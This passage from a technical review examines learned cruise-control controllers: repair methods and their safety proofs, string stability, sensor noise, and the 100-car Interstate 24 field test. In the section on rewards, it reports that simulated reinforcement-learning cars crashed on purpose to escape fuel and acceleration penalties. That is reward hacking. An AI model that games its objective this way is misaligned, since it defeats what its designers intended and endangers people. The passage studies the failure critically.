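3. Search for a patch, a stretch of replacement accelerations that removes the violation. It must start no later than the violation starts and end no later than the violation ends.
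4. Repeat the run with the patch in place and the network in control before and after it. If another violation appears, go back to step 2.
5. Add the states and accelerations of the corrected run to the training data, and retrain the network.

Suppose a car at 30 m/s approaches a lead car travelling at a steady 20 m/s, and its network brakes fully, at 3 m/s², only when the gap has shrunk to the safe distance of 52 m. If we ignore the car's response lag, the gap then falls as much as 5.6 m below the safe distance. A patch that starts the same braking 0.6 s earlier removes the violation.

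A patch has six parameters: its start, its end and four accelerations joined by straight lines. The search tries to raise the robustness value while keeping changes to the original accelerations as small and brief as possible. Limiting the changes should protect the car's other qualities and keep extreme commands out of the training data. A genetic algorithm starts with 40 candidate patches, then combines and alters the better ones over ten generations.

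These goals conflict, so the search produces a set of compromise patches instead of one best patch. Lyu and colleagues tested three ways of choosing from this set. MinSat selects the patch that only just satisfies the requirement, Similar selects the safe patch with the smallest change, and Random selects any safe patch.

### What counted as safe

The cruise-control tests used the MathWorks car model. The printed requirement is

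always, from 0 to 50 s: d_rel ≥ d_safe and v_ego ≤ v_set

with d_safe = 10 m and v_set = 30 m/s. A car that drives at 30.1 m/s on an empty road therefore counts as unsafe. The results do not separate speeding from short gaps, so they do not show how many of the unsafe runs involved any danger.

The speed limit also affects the search. The robustness value is the smaller of the two margins, so a car that drives at exactly the 30 m/s limit scores zero even with 20 m to spare. To score 1, it must stay at or below 29 m/s throughout. Maximising this value therefore favours slow driving, although MinSat counteracts this by choosing the lowest score that is still safe.

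The required distance is unclear as well. The formula sets it at 10 m at any speed, but the text describes it as a constant plus the ego car's braking distance, which would be 160 m at 30 m/s with braking of 3 m/s². In slides for a later project, *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues), the formula has the usual 10 m plus 1.4 s times the speed, or 52 m at 30 m/s. AutoRepair's tests probably used this rule too. If they used 10 m, a violation at motorway speed was close to a crash.

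### Mixed results for cruise control

Lyu and colleagues repaired two cruise controllers, one with three layers of 10 units and one with three layers of 30. The training algorithms they list fit a network to example commands, so both controllers appear to have been trained by imitation. They simulated 10,000 random runs to find failures to use in the repair, and another 1,000 for testing. The table shows the share of safe runs.

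| Setting | Smaller network, 10,000 repair runs | Smaller network, 1,000 test runs | Larger network, 10,000 repair runs | Larger network, 1,000 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 97.4% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| MinSat | 75.6% | 76.0% | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| Similar | 97.8% | 97.9% | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| Random | 96.3% | 97.1% | 71.9% | 72.3% |

Of the six repairs, two improved safety and four reduced it. The MinSat repair cut the larger network's unsafe test runs from 159 to 33 but raised the smaller network's from 26 to 240. The Similar repair lowered the smaller network's unsafe test runs from 26 to 21 but made the larger network slightly less safe.

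AutoRepair did better on the study's other systems, which included engine fuel control and a water tank. Across all systems, each setting improved four of the six networks. The largest gain was in fuel control, where the Random setting raised the share of safe test runs from 85.4 to 99.6 percent.

The failures seem to come from the retraining. Each corrected run is safe by construction, yet after MinSat the smaller network failed in 24 percent of the runs that had supplied its new training data. Either it had not learned to reproduce the corrections, or it had lost good behaviour while learning them. Lyu and colleagues also name the quality of retraining as a possible cause, and suggest adjusting the retraining settings or choosing patches differently.

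One possible reason is that a patch prescribes accelerations for one run, while the network needs a rule for every state. The search may find hard braking for one second in one run and gentle braking for three seconds in a nearly identical run. A network trained on both may learn something in between. This inconsistency should affect Random most. Random did worst on the larger network but best in fuel control, so the explanation is unproven.

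An engineer would have to retrain the network with several settings and keep the best result. The engineer would then need to test that network on new runs, because the best of three scores on the same runs is likely to overstate its performance.

### Effects on performance, and the cost

Lyu and colleagues also compared five other qualities before and after repair with MinSat: distance travelled, speed error while the car is safe, steadiness (the share of time the car meets the safety requirement), resilience, and comfort (measured by the largest jerk).

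They present the results as a chart of normalised values and give no numbers for any of the five measures. For the larger cruise controller, they write that the repair "barely harms" distance travelled or speed, but their discussion of cruise control does not mention steadiness, resilience or comfort. Steadiness and resilience are largely further measures of safety, so the main open question is comfort, which earlier and harder braking could reduce.

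The evidence that repair preserves performance comes mainly from one network and two measures. For the smaller network, the chart shows results from a repair that made the car much less safe, so even unchanged performance would not support the method.

Correcting one unsafe run took about 394 s for the smaller network and 559 s for the larger one, roughly 270 times as long as one simulation. Correcting all 318 unsafe runs of the smaller network took about 35 hours of computing, and correcting all 1,800 unsafe runs of the larger one took about 280 hours. The researchers spread the work over 20 cloud computers.

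### Changing only a few weights

A later method, ContrRep, avoids retraining the whole network. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that a few badly set weights cause the failures. An engineer first uses another program to identify suspicious weights, often those that are active when the car fails. ContrRep then searches for new values between half and twice the old ones, and scores each attempt by the share of test runs that meet the requirement. Unlike AutoRepair, it needs no corrected accelerations.

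The score counts runs that the change breaks as well as runs it repairs. If four of eight tests originally failed, and new weights repair two but break one that had passed, the score rises from four to five. This avoids much of AutoRepair's trouble, at least on the chosen tests, because the search would reject weights that lower the score.

Each score requires many simulations, so the researchers added a shortcut. They simulate the mildest failures first and, as soon as one remains unrepaired, assume that all worse ones are unrepaired too. They also simulate the narrowest passes first and, when one still passes, assume that the safer ones still pass. Lyu and colleagues report that the shortcut saves a lot of time and often reduces accuracy only slightly. But it can be wrong. In one invented example from their slides, new weights repair the worst failure but not the mildest, so the shortcut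 would miss the repair.

In tests on cruise control and fuel control, the repair method fixed failing runs and largely preserved passing ones. However, the researchers had introduced the faults themselves, so they knew that a few weights were to blame and that good values existed nearby. A network that never learned to brake in time may not have a small group of faulty weights to repair.

### Constraints from a failed proof

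Kresse and colleagues start repairs from a failed proof rather than failed runs. They named their method ReachECO after engineering change orders, which chip designers use to correct a finished circuit without redesigning it. They used ReachECO to correct their five cruise controllers, and the corrections removed the collisions in testing.

The controllers are logic circuits trained by gradient descent, like ordinary networks. The circuit first compares the gap and the relative speed with 81 thresholds each, producing yes-or-no values. These pass through two layers of 128 lookup tables. Each table has six inputs and stores one output bit for each of their 64 combinations. The number of ones in the final output determines the acceleration.

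The thresholds divide all possible inputs into about 6,700 cells, each with a single command. Reachability analysis, which follows all possible runs at once, therefore needs no approximation of the network. An engineer can also change the command in one cell without changing any other cell.

ReachECO follows the reachable states forward, one command at a time, until some of them lead to a crash. It then tries other commands in those states. If none works, it goes back one command and looks for a way to stay safe over a longer period. It records each success as a constraint, which lists the acceptable commands for a cell and for the cells the car may reach next.

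The program has to look back because correcting only the last command before a crash may be too late. For example, a car with the 100 m/s² brakes that the study assumes may be closing at 20 m/s with a gap of 1.9 m. Coasting for another 0.1 s would cause a crash. Full braking for that step would leave a gap of 0.4 m, but the car would still be closing at 10 m/s and would crash in the next step even under full braking. The program needs to correct the command before that, at a gap of 3.9 m, where full braking stops the approach with 1.9 m to spare.

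Constraints from different failures can conflict, because each cell can hold only one command. A solver looks for commands that satisfy all the constraints and stay close to the original controller's. If it finds none, the program goes further back in time. After each repair, the program repeats the forward analysis from the first step that the change could affect, since new commands lead the car into new states.

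The final patch is a small additional circuit. It adds a stored correction to the controller's output in the repaired cells and zero everywhere else. It works in parallel with the original circuit and causes no extra delay.

### Repair sizes and run times

The cruise-control repair covered starting gaps of up to 100 m with the ego car closing in. Within this range, it covered about 96 percent of the states from which a crash could still be avoided. Kresse and colleagues trained the controller five times with different random seeds and repaired every version. The table shows averages over the five versions for a program given the exact braking-distance rule and for one given only the rule that a collision is unsafe.

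| What the program knew | Cells changed | Lookup tables added | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact braking rule | 91 | 129 | 2 s |
| Only that a collision is unsafe | 153 | 211 | 19 s |

The original circuit, including the parts that compare thresholds and count ones, uses about 1,270 lookup tables. The patches made it 10 to 17 percent larger.

Without the braking rule, the program has to determine by search which states are already lost. For starting gaps of up to 30 m, with 11 commands to choose from, the repair took 29 s if the program stored the lost states it found and 163 s if it did not. For gaps of up to 100 m, it had to search at least 11 commands ahead. With 11 choices at each step, that could mean 285 billion sequences from a single state, so the researchers limited the search to full braking.

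That choice affects comfort, because the car now brakes as hard as it can in every cell that this version repaired, even where gentler braking a little earlier would have been enough. Kresse and colleagues do not report jerk. The reward, which is higher for gentle commands, rose for all five controllers when the program had access to the braking rule. Their average rewards ranged from 1,957 to 3,183 before the repair and from 3,754 to 3,943 after it.

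Almost all of this gain came from avoiding crashes, so the patches cost the safe runs little or no reward.

### Certified for unlimited time

The program proved all five repaired controllers safe with no time limit. It checks whether the states reachable after one more command all lie within the current set. If they do, the set is an invariant, so the car never leaves it. Every controller passed this check within the analysis limit of 200 commands, or 20 s of driving.

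"Unlimited" refers only to time. The proof assumes that the lead car never changes speed, that the ego car carries out each command at once, and that the measurements are correct. It also assumes braking at 100 m/s², which would let a car 100 m away avoid a collision even at a closing speed of about 140 m/s, or 500 km/h. Much of the certified range is therefore irrelevant to road traffic. A run also counts as safe as long as the cars do not touch, however small the gap becomes.

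Repairing the network for a car with weaker brakes would also require looking further ahead. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 100 m/s² stops closing in after two commands, while one that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 67. The repair may therefore take longer than a few seconds for a realistic car, unless the program is given the braking rule.

### Retraining against local patches

Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO with other repair methods on the same task. For two of these, they used a checker to find unsafe states and retrained the controller to brake fully in them. They included 100,000 examples of the original controller's safe driving in the retraining to preserve the rest of its behaviour. Another method, REASSURE, adds local patches to an ordinary network. The last row shows the further training on difficult starts, after which the controllers still crashed. Average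 change is on a scale where full braking is 1.

| Repair | Controller | Knew the braking rule | Proof | Time | States with a changed command | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | logic circuit | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining | logic circuit | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Retraining | ordinary network | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE | ordinary network | yes | not checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
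| ReachECO | logic circuit | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Further training | ordinary network | no | none, still crashed | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Retraining can therefore produce a provably safe controller if a checker supplies the failures and the engineer knows the right response. But it also changes the controller's behaviour in situations far from those failures. In the logic circuit, retraining altered almost every command, by an average of about a third of full braking, despite the examples meant to prevent this.

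The share of changed states exaggerates the contrast, because it counts even a difference of one millionth. For the ordinary network, retraining changed many more states than ReachECO did in the logic circuit, but the average change was the same. The ordinary network also crashed less often before repair, so it needed less repair, which probably helps explain why REASSURE's changes were very small. The checker could not handle the network with REASSURE's patches attached, so nobody knows whether that repair was complete.

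### Choosing between AutoRepair and ReachECO

No test has compared AutoRepair and ReachECO directly. In AutoRepair's best result for the larger network, 96.7 percent of runs were safe behind a lead car that sped up and braked, where "safe" probably meant keeping the full safe distance. ReachECO's proof shows only that the car avoids hitting a lead car moving at constant speed. The proof is much stronger evidence than the test runs, but it covers an easier requirement.

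AutoRepair works with many more controllers than ReachECO. It needs a simulation, which can be as detailed as the engineer likes, and a network that can be retrained. It gives no guarantee, and it can make a controller worse, as it did with the smaller network. ReachECO needs equations for the cars' motion and a controller with one fixed command per cell, so an engineer who already has an ordinary network would first have to train a new controller.

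ReachECO took seconds and AutoRepair took days, mostly because of the size of the problem each one handled. ReachECO's cruise task has two variables and simple equations, whereas AutoRepair ran a full car model hundreds of times for each correction. On a spacecraft docking task with four variables, ReachECO took between 15 and 65 minutes. The ReachECO paper names larger systems as the main remaining challenge.

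For cruise control, a runtime monitor is a strong alternative to both. Kresse and colleagues describe their patched controller as close to a safety layer compiled in advance, with no safety calculation left to do on the road. But the braking rule that made their repair fast is a single inequality, which a monitor can check ten times a second for any network with almost no computation. Repair is more useful where no such formula exists, or where a monitor would intervene so often that the ride becomes unpleasant.

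## From simulation to the road

Most evidence on learned cruise controllers comes from simulators in which the sensors are exact, the road is level and dry, and the car follows every command. The safety proofs and repairs rely on similar assumptions. For real cars, these assumptions are all wrong to some degree. Real cars also have traffic behind them, which two-car simulations leave out. Researchers have seldom measured these effects separately, so the sizes of several have to be calculated.

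### What simple models leave out

On a 5 percent downhill slope, gravity accelerates a car by about 0.5 m/s², so brakes that would slow it by 3 m/s² on level road slow it by only 2.5 m/s². At a closing speed of 20 m/s, matching the lead car's speed then takes 80 m instead of 67 m, unless the controller asks for more braking. Slope also affects fuel use. *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022) reports that slope and weather made fuel economy differ by 2 to 3 percent between the two directions of travel on a test track. The test used a real car in computer-simulated traffic, and the controller was not a neural network.

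A wet road matters mainly in an emergency. Tyres limit a car's deceleration to the friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² needs a coefficient of only 0.31, which wet asphalt normally provides and ice does not. But if rain lowers the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5, the shortest braking distance from 30 m/s grows from 57 to 92 m. Steering uses the same grip, and the vehicle model that Jiang and colleagues used for swerving on slippery roads includes this shared limit. At a coefficient of 0.5, a bend that requires 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration reduces the available braking from 4.9 to 3.9 m/s², an effect that a model with one straight lane does not include.

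Engineers can vary a car's physical properties in simulation. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) varies mass, air resistance, engine power, engine response and tyre grip for a learned controller that smooths traffic.

The comparison by Lin, McPhee and Azad isolated only one effect, delay, and their network handled a 0.4 s delay better than their basic MPC did. A production car's response is also less regular than a fixed delay. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, explain that the car's own cruise-control system interprets each acceleration request. It may brake, ease off the throttle, hold it or open it further, and no single formula predicts which.

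When another car cuts in, the measured gap drops in one step, for example from 52 to 20 m, and the controller's command may jump as well. Lee and colleagues therefore added a separate recovery mode for cars that accept acceleration requests. This mode restores a safe gap comfortably before the ordinary controller resumes. They do not count the short gap itself as a controller failure, because the controller could not have prevented it.

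Cameras estimate distance less accurately the farther away the lead car is. Some systems, as Bavalatti and colleagues describe, compare pictures from two cameras mounted side by side. The lead car appears at slightly different places in the two pictures, and

distance = f × B / shift

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing of the cameras and the shift is in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 m, a car 50 m away produces a shift of 6 pixels. If the software measures 5, it places the car at 60 m. At 30 m/s, where the MathWorks safe distance is 52 m, the controller would then act as if it had 8 m to spare when the car is 2 m too close. At 25 m, the same one-pixel error adds only about 2 m.

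### String stability

A controller can keep its own car safe and still make traffic worse for the cars behind it. When the first car in a line slows down briefly, the disturbance dies out if each following car changes its speed a little less than the one ahead. Engineers call such a line string stable. The disturbance grows if each car changes its speed a little more than the one ahead, and drivers far back may have to stop even though nothing blocks the road.

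A simple linear controller shows where the boundary lies:

a = k₁ × (gap − d_safe) + k₂ × (v_lead − v_ego)

Here k₁ sets how strongly the car reacts to an error in the gap, and k₂ how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. If every car in the line uses this controller and responds to commands at once, the line is string stable when

k₁ × T_gap² + 2 × k₂ × T_gap ≥ 2

With k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.3 and T_gap = 1.4 s, the left side is only 1.23. Speed swings that repeat about every 24 s grow fastest, by 7 percent from each car to the next. The table shows the result when the first car's speed varies by 1.5 m/s either side of 25 m/s.

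| Place behind the first car | Speed varies by | Largest shortfall from the safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | ±1.6 m/s | 1.1 m |
| 10th | ±2.9 m/s | 2.1 m |
| 20th | ±5.8 m/s | 4.1 m |

The twentieth car's speed swings between 19 and 31 m/s, but its gap never falls below 30 m. No car in the line collides, so a collision count would not reveal the problem. A test with a single follower could easily miss the problem too, because that car's speed varies by only 0.1 m/s more than the lead car's.

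Doubling the response to the speed difference, to k₂ = 0.6, makes this line stable. Increasing the time gap to 2.0 s also makes it stable, but at 30 m/s the longer gap reduces the capacity of a full lane from 1,895 to 1,440 cars an hour. A delay between command and response makes the stability condition harder to meet.

The problem is not limited to learned controllers. In *Multi-leader Adaptive Cruise Control Systems considering Sensor Measurement Uncertainties*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ni (2022) notes that many studies have found that production cruise-control systems do not guarantee string stability.

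### Learned control with noisy measurements

Ni's remedy is to track two vehicles ahead instead of one, so that the car can respond before the disturbance reaches the vehicle directly in front. On-board sensors can detect the farther vehicle, but their measurements of it may be highly inaccurate. Ni therefore trained cruise controllers with PPO, the algorithm Bravetti and colleagues also used, and tested them in a simulated line of cars with several levels of sensor noise.

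The lead car's behaviour varied during training. In one example it drives at 30 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² for 4 s, holds the lower speed for 2 s and then accelerates at 1.6 m/s². In another it starts at 25 m/s, accelerates at 1.2 m/s² for 3 s, holds the higher speed for 6 s and then slows at 0.6 m/s². These are moderate disturbances, since the braking car slows only to 22 m/s.

Ni compared two ways of handling the noise. The first is a Kalman filter, which predicts how the vehicles have moved since the last measurement and combines that prediction with the new reading, weighting each by its reliability. The controller receives only the resulting estimate. The second is a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier readings and learns during training how much weight to give them.

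With accurate measurements, the learned controllers kept the line of vehicles string stable, and tracking a second vehicle significantly improved both stability and comfort. With noisy measurements, the controllers with tuned Kalman filters damped disturbances best, but the ride was uncomfortable when the noise was large. The recurrent networks gave a more comfortable ride but lost some stability.

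These goals conflict, probably because the stronger reaction that stabilises the line also amplifies sensor noise. In the linear controller, a 0.5 m/s error in the measured speed difference changes the commanded acceleration by 0.15 m/s² with k₂ = 0.3 and by 0.3 m/s² with k₂ = 0.6, so doubling k₂ passes twice as much noise on to the passengers. Engineers can smooth the measurements first, but this delays the response and makes stability harder to achieve.

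Ni evaluated string stability and comfort, so the results show that noise worsens a learned controller's performance, but not how it affects collisions. Ni also lists other speeds, other traffic disturbances and lines of mixed vehicles as open questions.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The CIRCLES consortium tested learned cruise control on a public motorway. Its members are Vanderbilt University, Temple University, Rutgers University and the University of California, Berkeley. From 14 to 18 November 2022, they drove about 100 specially equipped cars in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. They wanted to damp stop-and-go waves and save fuel for everyone on the road, not to test emergency braking.

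Roads & Bridges' *I-24 Traffic Experiment Utilizes Technology to Study Traffic Jams* and Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describe a fleet of 100 Nissan Rogues, but Lee and colleagues also list Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. According to the Roads & Bridges article, 150 drivers spent 2,500 hours in the cars. Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles covered the test section. They record more than 150,000 vehicles a day, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

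The idea came from an earlier experiment with cars on a circular track, described in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017). Stop-and-go waves formed among the human drivers, and one controlled car then damped them. One of the control methods, an explicit formula, reduced the variance in speed by 50 to 80 percent and fuel use by 20 to 40 percent. None of the methods was a neural network, so damping waves does not in itself require one.

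On Interstate 24, a central server suggested target speeds, and a controller in each car determined how to follow them. The server's traffic data were averaged across all lanes over stretches of about half a mile and arrived roughly three minutes late. A car at 25 m/s travels 4.5 km (2.8 miles) in that time, more than half of the four-mile test section. The server therefore combined these data with speeds the test cars reported every second.

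### What the network could command

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe two learned controllers they developed. One commands acceleration, while the other, which the consortium used in the test, only changes the settings of the car's existing cruise control. Its network output a maximum speed and one of three following distances, which correspond to time gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 s. A driver can choose the same settings with buttons on the steering wheel.

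The controller consisted of two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph (97 km/h) and one for speeds above. Neither could make the car follow more closely than the shortest factory setting allowed, or command the brakes directly. The networks received a signal that showed whether another vehicle was within about 80 m, but not the size of the gap. The original cruise control measured the gap and kept the distance.

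This arrangement was less precise, but it was safer and worked on more cars. Only a few vehicles could have accepted acceleration commands, whereas nearly 100 could accept changes to the settings. Lee and colleagues point out that a controller that sends its own acceleration commands has to override the car's commands, including those from its safety systems, so the controller needs its own safeguards.

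For the acceleration controller, Jang and colleagues added such protection in simulation. The car brakes at 3 m/s², whatever the network commands, when the gap is at or below

6 × (1.133 × v_ego + 1 − v_lead)

in metres, with speeds in m/s. The factor of 1.133 and the extra 1 m/s make the ego car seem faster than it is. Without them, the required gap would be zero whenever both cars drove at the same speed. With them, two cars at 30 m/s must keep 30 m apart, which is still 22 m less than the MathWorks safe distance. Behind a lead car at 10 m/s, braking begins at 150 m, more than twice the 67 m that the car needs. The rule is therefore cautious about slow traffic and fairly permissive about steady close following.

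### Rewards that led to crashes

The first reward used to train these controllers led to unsafe driving in simulation. It only penalized fuel use and a multiple of squared acceleration, so driving could only lose points. Jang and colleagues report that simulated cars crashed to avoid penalties, which would work if a crash ended the run.

The researchers then added one point to the reward for every time step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits. The cars still crashed, and most of the controllers made fuel economy worse. In the next version, the reward also included the fuel use of the 24 cars behind, the network received the lead car's earlier speeds, and training accounted for results further into the future. The crashes stopped, but the car stayed as far back as the rules allowed. Adding a small penalty on the gap produced reasonable following distances.

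The researchers changed several things at once, so their record does not show which change ended the crashes. It does show that low fuel use was a poor measure of good driving, since, as they note, stopping the car saves the most fuel.

### Simulated gains and road results

Before the road test, the consortium compared candidate controllers in a simulator, with 4 percent of the cars controlled. The lead car replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24, and the human drivers were simulated using the intelligent driver model (IDM) with settings that make waves grow. The candidates included Microaccel, which does not use reinforcement learning. The table compares one version of it, Microaccel A, with the learned controller that the consortium chose. Both used the same speed planner.

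| Traffic | Fuel economy, human model | Learned | Microaccel A | Speed, human model | Learned | Microaccel A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 mpg | 34.6 mpg | 35.0 mpg | 11.6 mph | 12.7 mph | 12.1 mph |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 mpg | 46.0 mpg | 42.5 mpg | 40.1 mph | 39.3 mph | 39.8 mph |
| Free-flowing | 36.9 mpg | 36.8 mpg | 43.1 mpg | 71.9 mph | 72.1 mph | 63.6 mph |

The learned controller saved the most fuel in the stop-and-go wave, where consumption per mile fell by 17 percent. Microaccel A saved slightly more in the bottleneck. In free-flowing traffic, Microaccel A saved a lot of fuel by driving more than 8 mph slower, while the learned controller kept its speed and saved none. The learned controller increased traffic flow in all three cases, by 15 percent in the bottleneck and by less than 2 percent in the other two. The consortium used these results to choose its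 controllers, so the winner's scores are probably somewhat inflated.

The candidates also included a network trained to imitate an expert controller. To counter accumulated error, the training program ran the expert whenever the network reached an unfamiliar situation and added the expert's command to the training data. Over ten traffic scenarios, the network saved an average of 14.5 percent of energy and the expert 16.6 percent, although only the expert had live data about traffic farther ahead. The consortium did not use this network on the road.

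The simulator used a simplified model of the factory cruise control, which kept the distance to the car ahead. Lee and colleagues fitted the model to measurements from a Nissan Leaf and assumed that the other cars in the fleet would behave similarly. Before fitting it, they removed data from around lane changes. The model is therefore a weak guide to how a Rogue or a Cadillac responds when another car cuts in.

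An earlier trial of four learned controllers on the same motorway gives some reassurance. Jang and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of the cars in their simulator and found only a small difference between simulation and reality. Such a replay can check how the controlled car moves behind a given leader, but not whether the drivers farther back would react like the simulated ones. The fuel saving for the whole road depends on those reactions.

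*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of an account by Berkeley researchers, reports smaller waves in the 100-car test and an energy saving of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars. The 17 percent saving from the simulated wave falls within that range, but this only weakly supports the simulator, because the motorway carried a changing mixture of traffic.

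It is also unclear how much of the saving came from reinforcement learning. The summary describes all 100 cars as using learned controllers, whereas *Control of multi-agent systems* says the team tested several controllers, some based on mathematical models and some on AI. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, the consortium's own account of how the test was organised, also refers to various control algorithms. Separating their effects would require comparing periods when different controllers were used in similar traffic.

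Fuel savings and smaller waves measure performance, not how often a car came too close to the one ahead. Smoother traffic should reduce hard braking, and in simulation the acceleration controller absorbed waves by leaving longer gaps than the human model did. But other drivers are also more likely to cut into longer gaps. Even a perfect safety record on Interstate 24 would mainly be evidence that the network is safe when combined with factory cruise control, because the factory system kept the distance to the car ahead.

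### Cruise control in production cars

The factory systems the consortium relied on are difficult to compare with learned controllers. Each make responds differently to speed, gap and settings, and trade secrets limit what outsiders can find out. Lee and colleagues could not obtain the radar's distance measurements on some of the test cars. Researchers can measure how such a car follows another and whether it amplifies disturbances, but they cannot determine from its driving alone whether a formula or a neural network sets the acceleration.

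On the road, unlike in the simulations, a driver can also correct the controller. AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) describes systems that combine adaptive cruise control with lane centring as driver support, meaning that the driver must supervise them constantly and remains responsible for them. Collision rates from the road therefore include the effect of the driver's interventions. The driver is an imperfect safeguard, however, and Bavalatti and colleagues list over-reliance on the system among the problems of cruise control, along with bad weather and dirt or snow on the sensors.
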